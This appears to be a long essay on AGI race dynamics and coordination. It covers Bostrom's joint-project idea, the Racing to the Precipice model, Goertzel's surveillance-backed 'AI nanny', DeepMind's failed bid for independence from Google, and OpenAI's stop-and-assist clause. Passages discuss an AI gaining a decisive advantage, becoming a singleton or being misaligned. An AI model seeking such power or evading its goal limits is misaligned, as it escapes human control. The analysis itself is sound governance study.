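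A company could apply the principle by adopting a windfall clause. Its shareholders would keep profits up to some enormous ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and the rest would go to humanity at large. Signing would cost almost nothing, because hardly any company expected to earn that much. States could make a similar promise about output above, say, 90% of the world total. The weakness is that the promise would be very expensive to keep if the windfall arrived, and Bostrom noted that the guarantee was worth only as much as the trust people could place in it.

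Bostrom thought a joint international project would need extremely tight control. Its scientists might have to live in isolation and communicate with the outside world through a single monitored channel. Broad collaboration meant that many people would have a say in the project's aims, so in principle all of humanity could sponsor a project with only one scientist.

The project would also need to be willing to stop. Bostrom imagined a team that has spent years and millions of dollars on a promising prototype when it learns that a completely different approach would be a bit safer. He wanted a developer that would reliably give up the prototype, but thought such an institution would be hard to build.

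### How competition reduces safety in a simple model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had already turned the worry about races into a mathematical model. It has *n* teams competing to build the first AI, and uses three other quantities:

- Capability, *c*, is a team's skill and luck. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely.
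- Safety level, *s*, is the team's own choice. It runs from 0, for no precautions, to 1, for complete safety.
- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. Ability mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can gain a lot by taking fewer safety precautions when μ is small.

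Suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. This isn't as odd as it sounds, since a team may know its staff and budget without knowing how hard AI is to build. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ.
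- It had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

At equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so no team benefits from a small change. This gives *s* = μ/(*en*), and the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). If μ is at least *en*, every team chooses complete safety. The formula gives these risks for two and for five teams:

| Importance of capability (μ) | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
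|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| 2 | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |

When more teams compete, each is less likely to win, so each has less to lose by making its own AI more dangerous. Lower enmity between teams helps because losing to a rival matters less to each team.

If every team can see every team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With μ = 1, the average lead is a third of a point for two teams and a sixth for five. With full enmity, the risk of disaster is therefore 67% for two teams and 83% for five, compared with 50% and 80% when no team knows any team's capability.

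The risk also rises when each team knows only its own capability. For two bitter rivals with μ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero if neither knows either team's capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak has to take risks to win, and two teams that learn they are almost equally capable both have a reason to skimp on safety. Secrecy can therefore make the modeled race safer, although Armstrong and colleagues warned that it could also prevent the trust needed for an agreement.

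Bostrom writes in his book that more competitors mean more risk in every version of the model, but the formula for teams that know only their own capability has exceptions. At *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take chances in that version, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

The model assumes that all the teams are equally hostile, choose their safety levels once, and know exactly how much danger each choice creates. Armstrong and colleagues said that later versions could relax these assumptions. The model also leaves out the difficulty of alignment, which is a more serious omission for planning. A team that chooses *s* = 1 always gets a safe AI, so a project with no rivals would have no reason to fail. The model also assumes that the first AI settles the outcome, which Christiano doubted.

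Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, questioned whether safety and capability trade off so neatly. In comments in *Superintelligence 28*, the same reading group's notes on collaboration, he pointed out that researchers may care about safety and customers may reward careful companies. If AI had to work closely with people over long periods, making it safer might also make it more useful. A participant replied that planners should focus on cases where those incentives aren't enough. That is sensible advice for choosing what to work on, but it doesn't show that such cases are common.

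*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) presents a later model of competition between states, and some of its results are more hopeful. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

### An AI nanny and a CERN for AI

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had long worked on AGI designs, proposed a more direct way to gain time. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), he suggested building an AGI to keep dangerous technology under control for up to 200 years while people worked out how to create something better. He called the 200-year figure somewhat arbitrary.

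The nanny would have access to worldwide surveillance and control large numbers of robots. Its programmers would give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing things that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about them in advance. It would help end disease and scarcity, prevent technologies that threatened its work, and eventually hand control to a more intelligent AI.

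Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technological progress, that ever smaller groups will be able to do ever greater damage, and that people will become less able to stop them. He also thought an AI nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that stayed friendly while improving itself without limit.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that last step. According to *Nanny AI*, a reference entry on the forum LessWrong, they suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in Friendly AI. Freezing the AI's goals avoids the difficulty of preserving them through repeated self-modification, but the programmers still have to choose the right goals and make sure that the AI understands them. Goertzel wanted the AI to listen when thoughtful people said it had misunderstood, but he conceded that it might misunderstand this instruction too. Checking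 its decisions would not be easy, because his nanny would be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes.

Goertzel agreed that setting up the nanny would take either something close to a world government or one group installing it without asking anyone. He expected governments to cooperate more readily once the dangers were obvious.

Others looked to large scientific projects for a model. The International Space Station and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, show that countries can build very expensive things together. Bostrom thought these were imperfect precedents, because countries usually cooperated mainly to share the cost, and none of the projects had nearly the military importance of superintelligence. A country that thought it could build superintelligence alone might prefer to do so. It might also fear that its partners would use the shared research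 in a secret project of their own.

The Manhattan Project had enormous military importance. The United States shared it only with Britain and Canada and concealed it from the Soviet Union, its wartime ally. Forty years later, President Reagan offered to share his planned missile defence technology with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, since the Americans would not even share milking-machine technology. Bostrom concluded that countries might need a close and trusting relationship before they could work together on something so important.

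Compliance with an agreement would also be hard to verify. *Singularity Rising*, quoted in the discussion of the early forum post *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, imagines an American president who considers letting China inspect the US project in return for access to China's. He drops the idea because each country could show the other a fake project while the real one, with perhaps twenty engineers, continued in secret. The data centres behind frontier AI have since made such a deception harder. The post itself suggested that governments might still be easier to deal with than many private developers, since two countries can negotiate a treaty and respond to each other's behavior over time.

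### The case against merging projects

A joint project might be bad at building software. One participant in the discussion of *Superintelligence 28* compared Bostrom's proposal to the international effort to develop nuclear fusion, which had struggled with coordination. He argued that small teams of excellent programmers in one office do the best work, and suggested having one such team write the AI while outside teams checked the code for mistakes. A team that found a bug might earn the right to take over the writing.

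Slow decisions are partly an advantage for safety. A committee that takes six months to approve each training run might prevent a disaster, provided the project is more than six months ahead. If a rival is close, the same committee could lose the lead that was supposed to give the project time to be careful.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons, and that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian states. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. These proposals would combine one side's efforts so that it could win, whereas Bostrom had wanted rivals to combine so that they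 could slow down.

Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, examined the effects of such a merger. A single project would give thieves and spies fewer targets, and Western companies would no longer race one another. The effect on China was much less certain. If merging made the United States faster, a wider lead might give it room to be careful, or China might speed up in response. Bureaucracy could also slow the merged project.

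The model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows why China's reaction matters. When nobody knows who is ahead, risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. With μ = 1, three teams with an enmity of 0.5 face a 33% chance of disaster. If two of them merge and the two remaining teams become bitter enemies, with an enmity of 1, the chance rises to 50%. Merging reduces risk in this version only if enmity rises by a smaller factor than the number of teams falls.

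Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising AGI development would be good or bad overall, and tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. Several companies can limit one another, and a government can limit them all. If the government and the only AGI developer are effectively the same organisation, both checks disappear. They recommended trying to improve either arrangement instead of pushing for a single project. But every additional project is another chance for someone to build a misaligned AGI, so whether centralising is better depends partly on whether misuse of power or failed alignment is the greater danger.

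MIRI's own Technical Governance Team was harsher about a national project in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The team wrote that a US project would have to stay ahead of other countries, keep its technology from terrorists, avoid war, align its AI, turn its lead into a decisive advantage and prevent a power grab at home. It rated the risks of losing control of the AI, of war and of lasting bad government as high. Misuse by outsiders was the only risk it rated lower for a national project than for development by lightly regulated companies. The team preferred an internationally coordinated halt.

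More recent work on sharing control includes *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) from Forethought, the research organisation where Hadshar works. The series examines whether governments should develop AGI together. Its note *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if the intelligence explosion were large enough, the first successful project would gradually become a world government in practice. This outcome is close to Bostrom's singleton, though it could arise without anyone planning to take over.

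In a discussion of the series, Hadshar and Fin Moorhouse compared projects led by the United Nations, a single government, private companies and a coalition of countries. They also considered a model based on Intelsat, which countries created in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Under this model, governments would treat AGI as shared commercial infrastructure, and a US-led coalition would agree on who could join and how many votes each member had.

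## DeepMind's attempt to lead the field and stay independent

DeepMind probably came closer than any other company of its time to trying out the plan for a single careful AGI project. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010. They wanted to gather enough talent to stay ahead of everyone else, and to keep AGI out of ordinary corporate control once they had built it. Bostrom expected governments to take over any private project that came close to AGI, but DeepMind gave up its independence long before that point, when its founders sold it to Google in 2014.

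### What the founders intended

In a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) introduced, Hassabis recalled the business plan he took to investors in 2010: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." He used "solve intelligence" to mean building AGI, ideally while learning how intelligence works, and "everything else" to mean mostly science and medicine. His retelling of the plan includes nothing about rivals, safety or how fast to go.

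The fullest account of those is Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026). Bayesian Investor, reviewing the book, quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis never belonged to the "Singularity crowd" but shared its belief that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Mallaby seems to use "singleton" for a single leading project, whereas Bostrom used it for a single authority over the whole world. Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on creating safe superintelligence. Mallaby compares this to the Manhattan Project's secret camp in New Mexico and to the space station in the novel *Ender's Game*. He adds that the idea came up in conversation from time to time, which sounds more like a recurring hope than a plan with a budget and a starting date.

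Legg thought a team insisting on solving safety first would probably lose the race, which helps to explain why DeepMind started building straight away.

Much of this evidence is recent, and much of it comes from Hassabis. Mallaby spoke to him for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*, so the book and Hassabis's own interviews are not independent sources. Yudkowsky (2022), *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, is an older source, written in November 2017. Yudkowsky thought a project needed to be about two years ahead of anyone else, and said that an adequate advantage in resources "is explicitly what Demis was trying to achieve". He introduced this with "As I understand it", so it is second-hand, but he wrote it long before Hassabis began to speak publicly of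 regrets. It supports the claim that Hassabis wanted a large lead, but it is not evidence that he planned to use the lead to slow down.

### Why DeepMind sold itself to Google

DeepMind started with a couple of million dollars, and its founders took no salary. Their first big project was an AI that learned to play old Atari games using only the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen. At first it lost every game of Pong 21–0. Hassabis remembers this lasting between two and six months, while the money ran down and he wondered whether they had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won a point, and soon it was winning whole games. The same line of work led to AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

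Progress made DeepMind more expensive to run. Peter Thiel had invested in 2010 partly because so few people took AGI seriously. By late 2012 he had decided not to invest more, because the company had become too costly and, in his view, too mainstream.

At least three buyers were interested in DeepMind by early 2014. Facebook offered more money than Google, but Hassabis turned it down after talking to Mark Zuckerberg, who did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Elon Musk, who had already invested in the company, also tried to buy it. He may have helped start the bidding by boasting about his investment to Larry Page, a Google co-founder.

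Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. He also disliked spending his time on fundraising. According to Bayesian Investor, sources disagree about whether Google or Musk offered DeepMind more autonomy, so it is hard to say how much independence Hassabis gave up by choosing Google over Musk. Facebook's offer shows that a very rich company wanted to own a leading AI laboratory almost two years before OpenAI existed.

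### The ethics board and the attempt to leave

As part of the sale, Google agreed to an ethics and safety board. Suleyman pushed for it harder than the other founders did. DeepMind declined to say who sat on the board, so outsiders couldn't judge whether its members were independent or had the power to stop anything.

Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, heard DeepMind's plans at a board meeting at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Both then backed OpenAI, which started in December 2015 as a rival to DeepMind. Hassabis's side of the story, as Mallaby tells it, is that he had invited them in good faith and they had "used what they had heard to double-cross him". Even if that account is one-sided, a company that asks outsiders to oversee its most sensitive work has to tell them about it, and in 2015 many of the people who took AGI seriously enough to be useful overseers were also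 rich or skilled enough to compete.

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research unit on ethics and society, with Bostrom among its advisers. Studying the effects of AI is different from deciding whether to switch on an AGI, and the question of who would make that decision was becoming more pressing. Hassabis had a tense relationship with Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, around this time, and Pichai comes across in the book as rather short-sighted about AI's potential. Google's founders had a better sense of where AI was going but were no longer active enough to offset him.

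Their support might not have made DeepMind safer. Yudkowsky's 2017 document describes Page as expecting AGI to be friendly automatically, and therefore liable to object to alignment work as an attempt to keep an AI "chained up". If that is accurate, Page would have been a poor person to leave in charge of what DeepMind was building, even though he understood it better than the other owners did.

Hassabis and Suleyman tried to make DeepMind independent of Google again. They persuaded Hoffman, despite the earlier quarrel, to pledge $1 billion towards the effort, and lawyers and bankers spent three years pressing Google to agree. These details come from Mallaby's book, as reported in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). The outcome is better documented, because the *Wall Street Journal* reported it at the time, and *What's going on at Google's AI unit called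 DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarises that report. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. Google's parent company, Alphabet, called off the talks in late April 2021. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Suleyman had already left DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

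Leaving might not have worked. Hassabis had sold the company to get computing power, and an independent DeepMind would have had to buy it from somebody. Hoffman's pledge was large for its time, but OpenAI expected to lose $14 billion in 2026, and at that rate a billion dollars lasts 26 days. DeepMind's costs before 2021 were far lower, but they would have grown if it had tried to stay in front. Bayesian Investor points to OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that an independent company could raise enough money, though with difficulty. But independent companies still face commercial pressure. By early 2026 OpenAI was testing advertisements, while Hassabis said he felt no immediate pressure to make "knee-jerk decisions" about earning money.

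The plan needed ample resources and a cautious group with the authority to stop. Google supplied the resources and kept the authority.

### Did OpenAI's founding end the plan?

Yudkowsky blamed Musk for wrecking DeepMind's chance of a safe lead, saying that Musk "blew it up, started an openness fad and an arms race". Mallaby, describing the mood among people who had hoped for a single project, compares OpenAI's founding to the serpent's arrival in the Garden of Eden.

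This explanation is incomplete, because almost two years after OpenAI began, Yudkowsky still considered DeepMind the obvious candidate for an adequate lead, given its many excellent people and the tools it had not shared. He thought it would have to keep more of its research private and put less effort into kinds of AGI that nobody could align. DeepMind could do both regardless of what Musk did. It had published its results on Atari games in *Nature*, for example, where any rival could study them.

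DeepMind also underestimated scaling laws around 2019, and it fell behind for a while. Scaling laws are the finding that AI systems improve fairly predictably as developers add computing power and training data. According to Mallaby, Hassabis and his colleagues dismissed OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The Singularity Institute had made a similar bet in 2001, when Yudkowsky expected the best researchers to reach AGI first. A company with the best scientists can still lose its lead if the next advance depends mostly on engineering and bigger computers.

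Even then, the leading companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models. That changed in late 2022, when OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. Mistaken fear of a German atomic bomb had similarly sped up the Allies' own bomb project. Mallaby concludes that once the public had embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled". Five months later, Hassabis told him that it was "wartime".

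In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as Alphabet's latest move to avoid falling behind. Two years after failing to leave Google, Hassabis was running all of its AI work, including consumer products.

Mallaby leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable, even with a more cooperative group of founders and investors. Bayesian Investor is not convinced. Musk and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI, seem to have started the race for reasons that had nothing to do with China, and countries more hostile to each other than the United States and China have agreed on limits to nuclear weapons.

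That is a fair argument against treating competition between countries as the cause. But DeepMind's version of the plan still depended on every rich person or company that wanted AGI either supporting DeepMind or staying out. Musk, who was angry that Hassabis had rejected his bid, and Facebook, which still had money after losing to Google, could each hire researchers and start another project. Yudkowsky was probably right about what Hassabis wanted, but OpenAI's founding showed that this dependence had been a weakness from the start.

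It is also unclear what Hassabis would have done with a secure lead. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of him is that he is so consumed with winning, and with being the person who brings AI to the world, that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Bayesian Investor sees a related conflict between Hassabis's ambition to make great scientific discoveries and his ambition to guide humanity through its encounter with a new kind of intelligence, which Bayesian Investor thinks is a full-time job. Nobody can settle this from DeepMind's record, because the company never had a long lead when AGI was close enough to slow down for.

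### The slower path Hassabis says he wanted

Since 2025 Hassabis has said openly that AI did not develop the way he would have chosen. *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution,’* (Crouse, 2025) covered his interview with the *Guardian* that August, in which he said he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold", DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. DeepMind gave away its predictions for about 200 million proteins, although it could have charged a great deal for them.

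He gave more detail in a 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, which appears in Versolexis' *The hardest problem AI ever solved with Google DeepMind CEO*. In his ideal world, the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI, in something like CERN, and make sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take one or even two decades longer. In the meantime, developers would use what they had learned to build many systems like AlphaFold, each good at one task.

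The narrow systems are a reply to people who say that delaying AGI means delaying cures. If these systems can deliver many of the benefits, waiting does less harm. AlphaFold is the strongest example, but it also shows the limits of this reply. Hassabis says that knowing a protein's structure is only a small part of finding a drug, and that about 10% of drugs get through all the stages of clinical testing. More than three million scientists have used AlphaFold, but by his account the drugs it helped with had got only as far as clinical trials.

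At Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause in building bigger models if every other large AI company agreed to one. "I think so," he said, adding that he had always dreamed that researchers would collaborate as AGI came near. That condition would turn a local strategy into a unanimous one, a kind Yudkowsky dismissed as unworkable. Hassabis has also been pessimistic about collective action. In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, he doubted that people would act together quickly enough on climate change and put his hopes in new technology.

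His recollections agree with one another and with Mallaby's book, but he is helping to drive the race and so has reason to remember wanting a slower one. DeepMind's actions before 2021 are better evidence, and they mostly concern control. Its leaders negotiated with Google for three years, which shows that they cared a good deal about who would own AGI, but there is no comparable evidence that they arranged to build it more slowly.

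In June 2026, Hassabis was asked how the 2010 plan had gone, and he told his Stanford audience that in broad outline it had gone "unbelievably well". In the same conversation he described the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history, worried about a race to the bottom among the leading laboratories, and called for regulation that could keep up. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that he asked for safeguards during the "precious window before AGI arrives".

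By October he expected that window to be short. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that he told the *Wall Street Journal* AGI would arrive in two to three years. He had long estimated five to ten years, and at the start of 2026 he estimated three to five. Adding a decade or two to the latest forecast would put AGI between 2038 and 2049. But he also said that it was completely wrong to regulate something people did not yet fully understand, and that bad regulation would do more harm than too little. He may object only to the laws that governments were then proposing. Even so, he has not offered to slow down alone, his competitors have not agreed to stop with him, and he does not want those laws to force them to.

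Hassabis stopped running the laboratory in August 2026, when he became chairman of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He handed the daily work to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who reports to Pichai. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes both men's memos about the change. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. Pichai wrote, "We have to accelerate all this work."

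## OpenAI's promise to stop competing and assist

DeepMind's plan needed everyone else who wanted AGI to support it or stay out. OpenAI's founders did neither, because they thought it was dangerous for one company to lead. But in 2018 they promised that if a careful enough project got close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it finish. If it worked, that promise could turn a race back into a single careful project.

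### Why the founders wanted a second project

In a May 2015 email that came out in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not", and in that case "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested "a Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology on the world's behalf and the researchers would get start-up-like pay if the project succeeded.

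A month later Altman had a more detailed proposal. Seven to ten people would start work on the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". Where it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all". The proposal was very close to the plan for one careful project, with a different group in charge.

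The founders also wanted to spread power widely. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, hoped that OpenAI would enter the field "as a neutral group" and get people talking about humanity winning instead of any one company. In March 2016 he argued that if many AI agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep a bad actor in check. That works only if no AI can get far enough ahead to overpower the rest, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared that one could.

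It is hard to build the first AGI while keeping power spread out, and fear of DeepMind pushed OpenAI towards trying to build it first. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and accused it of a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led OpenAI's research, wrote that OpenAI had to produce the best AI results every year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought the hardware for AGI would cost less than $10 billion.

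That summer the founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company to raise the money, but could not agree on who would control it. OpenAI (2024) published the correspondence in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* to support its side of the lawsuit. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and to be chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 people.

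Sutskever and Brockman objected in a letter on 20 September, writing that OpenAI existed "to make the future good and to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis might create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI, but they feared he would keep control once the company got close to AGI, "despite current intent to the contrary". Musk ended the talks that day. In January 2018 he told them that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google", and he left the board the next month.

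Their argument also applies to OpenAI's later promise. If Musk's intentions in 2017 were a poor guide to what he would do on the verge of AGI, so were the intentions of anyone else who committed to a plan years in advance.

### From open research to the Charter

In January 2016 someone warned Musk that publishing AI research might make the world less safe, because a careless group with a lot of hardware could use it. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as AI came closer, and Musk answered "Yup". Sutskever wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He thought sharing was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

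OpenAI made the change public in April 2018, when it published its Charter. It was then publishing most of its research, but it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and to put more weight on sharing work on safety, policy and standards. The Charter also committed OpenAI to staying at the front of the field, because it believed advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over AGI.

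Brockman had explained the reasoning behind the Charter's best-known promise in an email that January. He wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety because "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and to make clear that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

### What the clause requires

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and warns that the last stage of its development could become a race without enough time for safety. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" it. People usually call this the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI would settle the details with each project separately, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two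 years".

It isn't clear whether the rival has to be ahead of OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI gives itself a 65% chance of reaching AGI within two years and gives a careful rival 60%. The rival meets the typical condition, so OpenAI should perhaps stop competing. But the clause is about a project that gets close "before we do", and by OpenAI's estimate this one hasn't. It is more natural to read the clause as requiring the rival to be ahead, which lets OpenAI keep competing for as long as it believes it is ahead itself.

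The two-year condition also leaves little time to act when projects are close together. No project meets it while AGI is ten years away, but once AGI is near, several might meet it within a few months of one another. A rival six months ahead of OpenAI and moving at the same speed would meet it about six months before OpenAI does. In that time OpenAI would have to notice, decide what to do and negotiate an agreement.

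The Charter does not say who decides whether a rival qualifies. OpenAI would have to estimate the progress of a company whose best work it can't see. The rival could let OpenAI inspect its work, but that would reveal its methods to a competitor that might decide not to stop. The problem is especially hard for a project that guards its research as well as MIRI wanted, because secrecy also hides how close the project is to AGI.

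Judging a rival's values is no easier. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all describe their purpose as benefiting humanity, and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic also promise to develop AI responsibly. All three qualify if a good mission statement is enough, but if OpenAI judges its rivals by their actions, it can probably find something to object to in any of them, and they can do the same to OpenAI.

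In 2018 DeepMind was the obvious candidate for OpenAI's assistance. Less than seven months before the Charter came out, two of OpenAI's founders had written that DeepMind's leader might create an AGI dictatorship. They would have had to change their minds about him before OpenAI could assist DeepMind under the clause.

"Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to a full merger. OpenAI might lend its computers, send its researchers or hand over its models. It might stop training new systems but keep selling the old ones. Computers are easier to transfer than people, since a researcher who distrusts the chosen rival can join a third company or start a new one. The clause also places no further conditions on the project that gets the help, so unless OpenAI negotiated one, the rival could use the extra resources to go faster.

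### An example with three laboratories

Suppose laboratories A, B and C are nearly equal and have all made OpenAI's promise. An observer who could see everything would give them a 60%, 56% and 52% chance, respectively, of reaching AGI within two years. Each laboratory knows its own chance but can't see its rivals' unpublished work, so it underestimates each rival's chance by 10 percentage points.

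| Laboratory | Actual chance | A's estimate | B's estimate | C's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| B | 56% | 46% | 56% | 46% |
| C | 52% | 42% | 42% | 52% |

Each laboratory believes that it is in the lead and neither of the others has a better-than-even chance. All three keep competing, and none has broken its promise.

If all three laboratories saw the actual figures, the result would depend on how they read the clause. If any careful rival with a better-than-even chance triggers it, each laboratory has to stop for the other two, leaving nobody to assist. If the rival must also be ahead, B and C should stop and help A. They would be giving up years of work over differences of four and eight points, which are far smaller than the likely error in any such forecast.

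The clause could still help a lot if B did join A. Suppose the three have equal computing power, A and C are each about two years from AGI, and progress is proportional to computing power. With B's computers, A could finish in one year, a year ahead of C. It could then spend up to a year on safety without finishing behind C. Research rarely speeds up in proportion to computing power, but this example shows how an agreement between two companies might create a lead where none of the three had one.

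It might also frighten C. C has made the same promise, but it may think that A is reckless, or that A and B have joined forces to shut it out. In the model of racing teams, merging two of three teams makes disaster more likely if it makes the remaining rivals hostile enough. C might respond by cutting its safety work. If C also considers itself the careful one, it will see these cuts as responsible, because it will think the wrong project is about to win.

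### The capped-profit company and Microsoft's veto

OpenAI soon needed far more money than donors would give. In December 2018 Musk told the founders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment but capped investors' returns. The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which controlled the company.

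The founders tried to protect the promise when they made this change. The draft announcement that Altman sent to Musk repeated that OpenAI was willing to merge with a project that shared its values, even if investors got less money or none. Investors and employees had to sign agreements putting the company's duty to the Charter ahead of their own returns. Only a minority of directors could have a financial stake, and those directors could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

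Microsoft's investment later that year seems to have weakened these protections. According to a *New Yorker* investigation that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*, Dario Amodei, then a senior researcher at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to that demand. As the deal was closing, Amodei found a provision that let Microsoft block OpenAI from merging with anyone. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. The investigation reports that Altman denied the provision existed, and Amodei read it aloud to him.

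According to Tech Brew's summary of the same investigation, the account of Amodei's part in the dispute comes from his own notes. He later co-founded Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, so he isn't a neutral witness. A veto over mergers wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from halting its own training or sharing safety research. But it gave a company that had just paid for a share of OpenAI's success the power to block a merger, the fullest kind of assistance.

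Amodei had fought hardest for a promise not to race. After his departure, he led another laboratory that considered itself the careful one, which is the situation the clause handles worst.

### The clause's standing in 2026

OpenAI became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose alongside profit, in October 2025. Its original plan for the change did not mention the clause. The attorneys general of California and Delaware required the new company to adopt the Charter as its principles for carrying out its mission, and a lawyer in the Delaware office called this "one of the key concessions that we got". Not For Private Gain, a coalition that campaigned against the change, pointed out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the clause was not in the company's certificate of incorporation, where the coalition thought it would have to be to bind the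 company legally.

The restructuring also removed the profit caps and the nonprofit's right to govern AGI once OpenAI had built it. In return, the nonprofit received a 26% stake in the company, then worth about $130 billion. It will get more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The nonprofit, which is supposed to put humanity first, would therefore lose a great deal of money if OpenAI stopped competing.

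In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omitted the promise. Euronews (2026) reported that the company would no longer step aside for a safer competitor. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) instead expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

A joint slowdown would suit three nearly equal laboratories better, because they wouldn't have to agree on who was ahead or whose values were best. But Altman didn't say what conditions should trigger it, and OpenAI didn't commit to stopping if the others refused.

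The new approach also fits one of OpenAI's founding aims better than the clause did. In April of that year, Altman wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things, and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". Helping a single project finish first would give that project this power, however careful it was.

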